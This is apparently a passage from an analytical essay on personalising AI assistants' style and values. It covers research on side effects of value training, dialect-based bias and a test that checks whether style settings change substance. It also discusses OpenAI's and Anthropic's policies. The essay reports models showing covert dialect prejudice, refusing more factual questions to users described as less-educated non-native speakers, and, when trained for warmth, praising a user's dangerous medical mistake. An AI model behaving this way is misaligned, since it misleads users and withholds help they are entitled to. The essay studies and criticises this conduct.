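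The shared rise in validation probably comes from the data. Empathy was by far the most common of the 15 traits, so a reply chosen for its fairness may well have been empathetic too. But the researchers compared their models with untrained versions, so any preference training might have produced part of the rise. Shi and colleagues raised the same objection about warmth.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked whether a developer could foresee such effects. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, trained four open models on single values, and tested them on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. Let $a$ be how far a model's actions favour some other value before training, from 0 to 1, and $a'$ the same score afterwards. The effect on that value is

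$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

For example, if training on honesty raises a model's score for privacy from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half the remaining gap and $G = 0.5$. If the score instead falls to 0.45, $G = -0.25$.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely correlated with $G$ (0.05), so a developer can't tell from the names of two traits whether training on one will change the other. Similarity between the model's activations when it acted on each value correlated more strongly, at 0.45, but that still leaves most of the variation in $G$ unexplained. A developer can use activation similarity to decide what to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

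Fitting a model to one person's values has also had side effects. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 2 7B, an old model, on 154 profiles of Schwartz's values, most of them from real survey respondents. On prompts that invited abuse, the original model produced toxic text 17% of the time and the trained versions 31%, although their training data contained almost no toxic text. When the profile was put in the prompt instead, the rate was about 18%.

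### The user's own style as evidence

An assistant can also change its answers because of how a user writes, even if nobody has asked it to adapt. The best-known demonstration is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), by Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King. They showed models short texts in African American English and Standardised American English, some matched in meaning, and asked about the writer. The models, which included GPT-4, assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In an imaginary murder trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in Standardised American English. When asked directly about African Americans, the newer models answered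 much more favourably, so training had hidden the prejudice without removing it.

A user's language proficiency can also affect whether a model answers. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of factual questions when a short biography described the user as a less educated non-native speaker of English, against 3.6% with no biography. Because the biography stated the user's background, this is weaker evidence about how models react to imperfect English itself. But the study by Kearney and colleagues described earlier shows that ordinary conversation can be enough to shift a model's advice about health and pay.

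Studies of how a prompt's politeness affects answers have produced conflicting results. Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that rude prompts often made answers worse. Dobariya and Kumar found in 2025 that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very rude, but 80.8% when they were very polite. That four-point difference is small because the test used only 50 questions, each written in five tones.

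Emotional wording has larger effects in some models. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to questions whose answers should have stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes took distress as a sign of what the user needed and referred them to crisis support instead of answering. But the same sentences made models more honest on MASK. Lu and colleagues found that emotionally vulnerable users could draw a model away from its usual assistant persona altogether over a longer conversation.

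Inferring a value from style takes two uncertain steps, from the style to a group and from the group to the value. Suppose a user asks about their ailing father in formal, old-fashioned English. Assume that half of all users belong to an older group, that this style raises the chance to 80%, and that 60% of the older group and 40% of everyone else would put family first. The chance that this user would put family first is then

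$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

The style has moved the estimate only from 50% to 56%. But if the assistant always acts on the more likely answer, it will tell every user who writes this way to leave their job, and 44% of them will get advice that goes against their priorities.

### A before-and-after test

Before offering a style setting, a developer can test whether facts, advice and refusals stay the same when it changes:

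1. **Choose difficult prompts.** Some users should be mistaken, some upset, and some should ask for things the assistant ought to refuse. The standard benchmarks Ibrahim and colleagues used mostly failed to reveal the harm from warm training.
2. **List the substance of the default reply.** The list covers each claim, recommendation, warning and refusal. The developer checks that it is right and marks the items that could affect a user's safety or decision as critical.
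3. **Generate more replies.** The model answers each prompt once in every style and once more in the default style, because two replies to the same prompt differ a little anyway.
4. **Compare each new reply with the list.** The checker records items that the reply has lost or changed, and any claims it has added.

The checker needs to see the default reply or its list. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues banned certain words and punctuation, then had a model rate the replies. Quality seemed to drop by 3.5% when the model rated each reply separately, but the drop was 23% when it compared replies side by side.

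Here is an invented prompt: "I'm worried sick about my dad's heart. If he gets chest pain I'll tell him to cough hard, because that stops a heart attack. What else should I do, and how many of my neighbour's heart tablets can I give him?"

| Item in the default reply | Default again | Warm | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coughing won't stop a heart attack** (critical) | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| **Call an ambulance at once** (critical) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
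| **He should chew an aspirin unless he is allergic** (critical) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| **Sit him down and keep him calm** | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| **Refusal to suggest a dose of the tablets** (critical) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| **Items kept** | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Claims added** | None | "Your plan is a good one" | None |

All three replies keep four of the five items, so they would score the same on a simple count, even though the warm reply omits the correction and praises the mistake. The developer should therefore count the prompts on which a reply omits or changes a critical item, or adds a false claim.

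Suppose that over 200 prompts this happens 8 times (4%) with the second default reply, 26 times (13%) with the warm one and 10 times (5%) with the concise one. The warm setting adds 9 percentage points to the ordinary variation, with a standard error of about 2.8, so it fails. The concise setting adds 1 point, with a standard error of about 2.1. That is no evidence of harm, but it doesn't rule out an increase of 4 or 5 points, so a developer who cares about a difference that size needs more prompts.

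If a setting fails the test, the developer can have the model answer in its default style and then rewrite the answer. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues banned commas or the word "the", Llama's replies fell to 49% of their usual length, but they stayed at 96% when the model wrote a normal answer first and then removed the banned items. Length is only a rough sign of content, and a warm rewrite could still leave out the remark about coughing, so the rewritten replies have to pass the same test.

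## Which features users can safely set

A style setting can pass the before-and-after test and still serve a user badly. Suppose an assistant turns curt with one user because of a few old ratings. It may keep every fact and warning, but the user can't tell why it went cold or how to change it back. So a setting counts as safe here only if it meets three criteria:

- **Same substance:** the assistant's claims, stated confidence, warnings, advice and refusals stay intact.
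- **No harm to others:** the setting doesn't put anyone else at risk or help the user to wrong them.
- **User control:** the user can see the setting and reverse it.

The first criterion applies to settings, not to facts about the user. An assistant that remembers that a user takes lisinopril should change its advice about ibuprofen, because anyone who takes lisinopril should get the changed advice. Taken literally, the criterion would also forbid most short replies, since they leave something out. A short reply must keep anything that could affect the user's safety or decision.

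In the table below, "open" means users can set the feature freely and the assistant can also learn it from their ratings. "Open within limits" means the same, but only for changes that don't affect the substance. "Not to be inferred from ratings" means the assistant should change the feature only when the user asks, and should refuse some of those requests.

| Feature | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
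| **Layout** | Open | Lists and paragraphs can hold the same content, and the user sees the difference at once. |
| **Formality** | Open | Forms of address and choice of words rarely change the message. |
| **Length** | Open within limits | A short reply can drop examples and background, but not a warning or a condition. |
| **Reading level** | Open within limits | Simple words suit most advice, but the reader still needs the exact dose or deadline. |
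| **Humour** | Open within limits | A joke can make a serious warning sound optional, or demean somebody else. |
| **Warmth** | Open within limits | Sympathy leaves the advice alone, but praise for the user's plan endorses it. |
| **Blunt criticism** | Open within limits | The user can choose how a verdict sounds, but the evidence decides how bad it is. |
| **Hedging** | Open within limits | The user can do without courtesies, but still needs to know about real doubt. |
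| **Willingness to take positions** | Not to be inferred from ratings | Someone who picks an opinionated reply may simply share the opinion. |
| **Refusal thresholds** | Not to be inferred from ratings | A low rating for a refusal doesn't show that helping would have been safe. |
| **Moral or political stance** | Not to be inferred from ratings | A few choices are weak evidence of a person's values, and the user never sees the advice they would otherwise have got. |

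Even a setting that users are free to change needs testing on the model that will use it, because two small models covered their topics less thoroughly when asked for a professional tone.

Ratings are least reliable as evidence of when an assistant should refuse. Someone who wants help poisoning a neighbour will dislike every refusal, so an assistant that learned when to refuse from each user's ratings would become most permissive with the people it most needs to refuse. Users can reasonably ask for some changes, such as swearing or gorier fiction, but then the developer knows what they are asking for and can decide whether to allow it.

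### Brevity, bluntness and fewer hedges

The rows below show how three of the limits work. The first shortens the careful ibuprofen reply from the four-part test, the second gives feedback on the opening of a novel, and the third answers a tenant who wants a deposit back.

| Setting | Within the limit | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| **Brevity** | Preferably paracetamol. One ibuprofen is probably fine, but it can strain the kidneys with lisinopril. Ask a pharmacist before taking it beyond a day or two. | Yes, one is probably fine. |
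| **Bluntness** | Cut the first four pages. Nothing happens until Anna finds the letter. | Four pages of nothing. You obviously can't write. |
| **Fewer hedges** | You have about an 80% chance of getting the deposit back. | You'll get the deposit back. |

The careful reply had 37 words and the acceptable short one had 26. A five-word reply would lose the recommendation, the warning and the time limit. The shortest safe length therefore depends on the question, and a fixed word count for every reply will eventually cut something the user needs. It is safer to ask the assistant to keep warnings and conditions and shorten everything else.

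The contemptuous feedback on the novel is both less pleasant and less useful. It replaces a comment on four pages with a claim about the writer that four pages can't support, and it no longer says what to cut. A user who asks for brutal honesty may enjoy the insult, but the honesty they asked for is in the advice to cut the pages.

Suppose the usual reply about the deposit was "If you don't mind my saying so, I'd be inclined to put your chance of getting the deposit back at about 80%." Without the courtesies, the tenant still gets the same estimate. If the estimate is rough, the plain version has to convey that too, perhaps by giving a range of 60% to 90%. Numbers suit people who dislike hedging, because numbers can express doubt without sounding timid.

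### Benefits, risks and bounds

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of personalisation. Preference personalisation, which corresponds roughly to style, adapts how the assistant communicates, for example in length, formality and technicality. Value personalisation adapts the assistant to the user's ideology or values. Knowledge personalisation uses what the assistant has learned about the user, such as their medication.

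Their later article, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, gives a definition that covers all three. An ordinary language model picks each word $w_t$ with a probability that depends on the words before it, while a personalised model's probability also depends on the user $U_i$:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \quad\text{becomes}\quad p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$$

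Nothing in the formula restricts what $U_i$ may change, which is why the question of bounds arises. Kirk and colleagues list the benefits and risks in pairs, because the same property often produces both. These are some of the pairs:

| Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|
| **Usefulness:** replies fit the user's needs better. | **Dependency:** the user relies on the assistant too much. |
| **Respect for values:** replies suit different ethical beliefs. | **Bias reinforcement:** the user hears their own views back. |
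| **Autonomy:** the user controls how the assistant behaves. | **Profiling:** the system sorts people into categories without their consent. |
| **Companionship:** the assistant seems to understand the user. | **Anthropomorphism:** the user treats it as a person and confides too much. |
| **Representation:** no single culture sets the default. | **Polarisation:** society splits into groups that share less and less. |

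The main risks depend on how the system learns. Kirk and colleagues expect more profiling when the system infers traits from a user's behaviour, and more reinforcement of existing tastes when it learns from ratings. They also do not assume that a personalised assistant gives people what they would want on reflection.

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits, in which no lower tier can permit what a higher one forbids. The first is the law, which rules out incitement to genocide, for example, whatever a user or company wants. The second is the developer's own rules, which may differ, so one company might let users adopt far-left or far-right assistants while another keeps to the centre. Users decide whatever remains. They suggest that people might have complete freedom over reading complexity and style, since these make an assistant easier to use and pose few risks to others.

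Their reason holds for risks to other people, but they overlook risks to the user. If a simplified drug leaflet omits the maximum dose, it endangers only the person who asked for simple language, and that person doesn't know anything is missing. The tiers also specify who may decide about political personalisation but leave the hardest question, what to decide, to each company.

Gârbacea would let users set style, tone, length and expertise, require safeguards such as transparency and user control for value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone. The principle is that users may control what mainly affects themselves, while behaviour with "external effects" stays universal. This explains why an assistant shouldn't help anyone build a bomb, but not why accuracy should be universal, since a false answer about somebody's own rash may harm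 nobody else. A better reason for keeping accuracy universal is that people who ask a question want the true answer and can't object to a false one if they don't notice it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic permit

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version, published on 29 October 2026 and organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, style should now depend more on what users like.

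The Spec ranks its rules by who can override them. Users can't change the top level, which only OpenAI sets. They can override a "user-level" principle, but only explicitly, whereas a "guideline" is a weak default that hints from the context can override (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Objectivity is one of the stronger defaults. Users may ask the model to argue from a particular viewpoint, but it shouldn't adopt one by guessing what they would like, as a Taiwanese news report notes (林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*). The table above draws the same line for moral and political stance. OpenAI had already promised in the previous year's version, *Model Spec* (2025), that personalisation in ChatGPT would "never override any principles above the 'guideline' level".

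It therefore matters a lot which rules are only guidelines. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, objectivity and the ban on sycophancy were user-level rules in February 2025, but expressing uncertainty was a guideline. This meant a model could drop its hedges because a user seemed to prefer confident answers. That is too loose by the criteria used here, since the user would get a different claim without having asked for one.

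The October 2026 version also has rules for using memories and earlier chats. The model should separate what a user said from what it has inferred, and it shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference never outranks an explicit instruction of equal or higher standing. Some information belongs only in some settings. In one of the Spec's examples, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. KIberblick reports a further aim, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation. This is a good standard, but a user can't check it from one reply. OpenAI could check it by running the same prompts with and without the user's profile and publishing how often the substance changed. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully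 follow the Spec.

The instructions OpenAI retired as style guidance included "love humanity" and "be curious". Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is more than a stylistic preference. The distinction between style and values supports him, because an assistant that cared less about people could give different advice in the same tone. OpenAI was therefore wrong to label the instruction as style, though the practical loss may be small because OpenAI still asks the model to act with care in the new Spec.

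Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that relies more on character and judgment than on ranked rules. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's update has widened this difference between the two companies, but their positions on style are similar. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask for crude language and blunt or harsh feedback, but Claude should still be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and convey only as much confidence as it has. Claude shouldn't normally volunteer opinions on divisive political questions, but where the evidence is clear it should say so plainly.

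The constitution also allows at least one change of substance. Users who talk about personal struggles can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided that nothing they say suggests a risk. This would fail the first criterion because it removes a recommendation, but it still seems reasonable. The user has heard the recommendation and asked for it to stop, and Claude can bring it back if the situation changes. Neither reason would apply to a system that dropped the recommendation because the user gave such replies low ratings.

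Most settings in the products concern manner. ChatGPT has the menus described earlier. In November 2024 Anthropic gave Claude formal, concise and explanatory styles, and let users create their own by uploading a sample of writing. A style made from a sample suits drafting letters in the user's voice, but a person who writes formally may not want to be answered formally. Google added a page for saved preferences to Gemini in the same month. In August 2025 Gemini began to draw on past chats by default in some countries, though users can turn this off.

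Menus like these make user control easy, since the user picked the setting and can find it again. Giving users control over memory takes more work. OpenAI shows ChatGPT's saved memories, including preferences about replies, in a searchable list. A list in plain words meets the third criterion far better than PRISM-X's unreadable codes, but it only helps if it includes everything that shapes the replies.

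### Should an assistant adapt to its user's values?

An assistant that gives everyone the same moral advice still reflects particular people's values. Kirk and colleagues complained in 2023 of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", pointing out that about 20 people had supplied 80% of one early preference dataset and that five had supplied half of another. Researchers have since consulted far more people, but the 21 models described earlier still wrote mostly secular and self-expressive replies. When asked what a wedding looks like, one of OpenAI's early systems described a Western one.

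More data wouldn't make a single default neutral. Gârbacea argues that any method of merging conflicting preferences has to favour some people over others, an idea she takes from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can meet a short list of fair-sounding conditions. She concedes that the theorem doesn't formally apply to reward models, but her conclusion doesn't really depend on it, since an assistant has to put family first, put career first or let the user decide, and each of these is a choice about values.

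Some differences in values also call for different help. Suppose a Catholic couple who accept their church's teaching ask what they can do about infertility. The church rejects IVF, so a reply that recommends only IVF is no use to them. They need to hear about the treatments they would accept. Their beliefs don't change the success rates, only which options are worth recommending, and they are surely entitled to decide that for themselves.

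However, personalisation could also create echo chambers, make people easier to manipulate and harm third parties. Someone whose assistant always reasons from their own values may meet few good opposing arguments and overestimate how many people agree with them. Their values may also stop developing, since people often revise their views after running into something that doesn't fit. Gârbacea calls this value lock-in. The effect could go deeper than that of a social media feed, because an assistant interprets the news as well as selecting it.

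Gârbacea replies that a shared default narrows opinion too. She cites research that linked heavy use of language models to a nearly 70% rise in the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She adds that many people don't want to live in a bubble, and that a system could respect this wish along with their other preferences. For example, it could give the Catholic couple the advice they asked for and mention in a sentence that other couples in their position choose IVF. This would answer much of the objection, but only if the developer requires that sentence. A system that learns from ratings would probably drop it, since PRISM-X's participants rated agreement highly.

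The objection that personalisation enables manipulation is harder to answer. A profile of someone's values can also be used to choose arguments that will persuade them to buy a product or vote a certain way. A system could even shift people's preferences gradually and then cite the new preferences as proof that it serves them well. Gârbacea replies that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also manipulation, but that stretches the word. A common default can be biased, but journalists and researchers can test it, whereas outsiders can't see what an assistant tells one person based on a private profile. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or time spent on the site. The promise is welcome, but outsiders need some way to check that the company keeps it. Storing less about people's values would also help,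 because there would be less information to exploit.

The objection about third parties needs a narrower definition of harm than "affects somebody else". The user with the ailing father will affect him by either leaving the job or staying, whatever the assistant advises. But if a man says that a wife should obey her husband and asks how to stop his wife from taking a job, his values don't entitle him to help in controlling her. Bounds like those of Kirk and colleagues work well enough for cases like his, but they help less with disputes over who counts as harmed, such as those about abortion or eating meat, because people who disagree about values there also disagree about where the bound should be.

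On balance, the case for adapting advice to people's values is good, on condition that the assistant treats everyone by the same rule:

$$\text{advice} = f(\text{facts}, \text{priorities})$$

The user supplies the priorities, and the assistant applies the same $f$ for everybody. Two people with the same facts and priorities then get the same advice, however they write and whatever group they belong to. This also makes it possible to hold a company to account for a billion different assistants, because an auditor can enter one set of facts with several sets of priorities and check whether the advice changes as it should. An auditor could not do this if each person's values were stored in an unreadable code.

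### Stated and guessed values

The rule works only if the priorities are the user's own. OpenAI says one aim of ChatGPT's memory is to follow the preferences people express, and gives the example of a vegetarian. For many vegetarians this is a moral or religious commitment, so ChatGPT already personalises values in this sense, and few people would object. But suppose the system guessed that a user was vegetarian because they had chosen three lentil recipes in a row. It would stop suggesting chicken, and the user might never find out why.

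Whether to act on a guess or ask depends on what a mistake would cost. If the guess has probability $p$ of being right, a wrong guess costs the user $L$ and answering a question costs them $q$, then guessing is better when

$$(1-p)\,L < q, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{q}{L}$$

Suppose the bother of answering a question counts as 1 unit of harm. A reply that is too long might do 2 units, so the assistant can go ahead without asking if it is more than 50% sure that the user wants a short one. Leaving a job for the wrong reason might do 200 units, so the assistant would need to be more than 99.5% sure which priority the user puts first. The earlier estimates were 60% from one choice between replies and 56% from a formal way of writing. Letting people see and reverse a setting lowers $L$, the harm from a wrong guess, which is another reason to treat layout more freely than moral advice.

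The Model Spec gives a related reason for asking. Mowshowitz quotes its warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces the person's judgment with its own. If a user dictates an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't send a milder one on the assumption that they would be grateful later. Similarly, if a user says that career comes first but sounds guilty about it, the model can mention the guilt and let the user decide what it means.

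A user's stated values can go out of date, and they don't settle questions of fact. If a user says "I'm putting my career first this year", an assistant that still relied on this five years later would be guessing at their values again. Someone who says that parents should decide about vaccines has expressed a value, but the assistant should still correct any mistake they make about what vaccines do.

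### A user who keeps picking blunt replies

Suppose a user has compared 20 pairs of replies in which one was blunter, and picked the blunter one 16 times. Someone choosing at random would do that, or pick it even more often, only 0.6% of the time. A developer could handle the pattern like this:

1. **Check what else differed.** In 12 of the pairs the blunt reply was also much shorter, and the user picked it 11 times. In the other eight the replies were about equally long, and the user picked the blunt one five times, which someone choosing at random would match or beat 36% of the time. So the user seems to like replies that are short, blunt or both, and the record doesn't show which.
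2. **Check where the choices came from.** If all 20 pairs were reviews of the user's code, they are evidence about code reviews, and not about how to discuss an illness in the family.
3. **Separate the parts of bluntness.** Leaving out greetings and compliments, and putting the verdict first, affects only manner. Volunteering more criticism, judging more harshly, dropping real doubts or recommending tougher choices would change the substance, so the assistant leaves these as they are.
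4. **Ask about what the choices can't settle.** One question will do: "You often pick short, direct replies. Should I keep them short, skip the pleasantries, or both?" If the user says they want honesty, the assistant can ask whether that includes problems they haven't asked about.
5. **Save the answer where the user can find it.** The entry might read "In code reviews, give the verdict first and skip the pleasantries. Keep all warnings." The user can edit or delete it, and the software lets later ratings adjust only the features it names.
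6. **Check the replies.** The developer runs the before-and-after test on the setting. If the user starts to pick gentler replies, the assistant asks again.

If the user ignores the question, the assistant can still try leaving compliments out of its code reviews and tell the user it has done so. A mistake would do little harm, and the user could reverse it in a few words.

Some months later, this user writes that their father can no longer live alone, and asks whether to leave their job to care for him. The saved entry covers only code reviews, so the assistant replies in its usual gentle manner and says how sorry it is. It doesn't know how the user ranks family and career, so it gives advice for either case: "If caring for him yourself matters more to you than your career, it makes sense to leave the job. If your career matters more, it makes sense to keep it and arrange for someone else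 to look after him. Which is closer to how you feel?"
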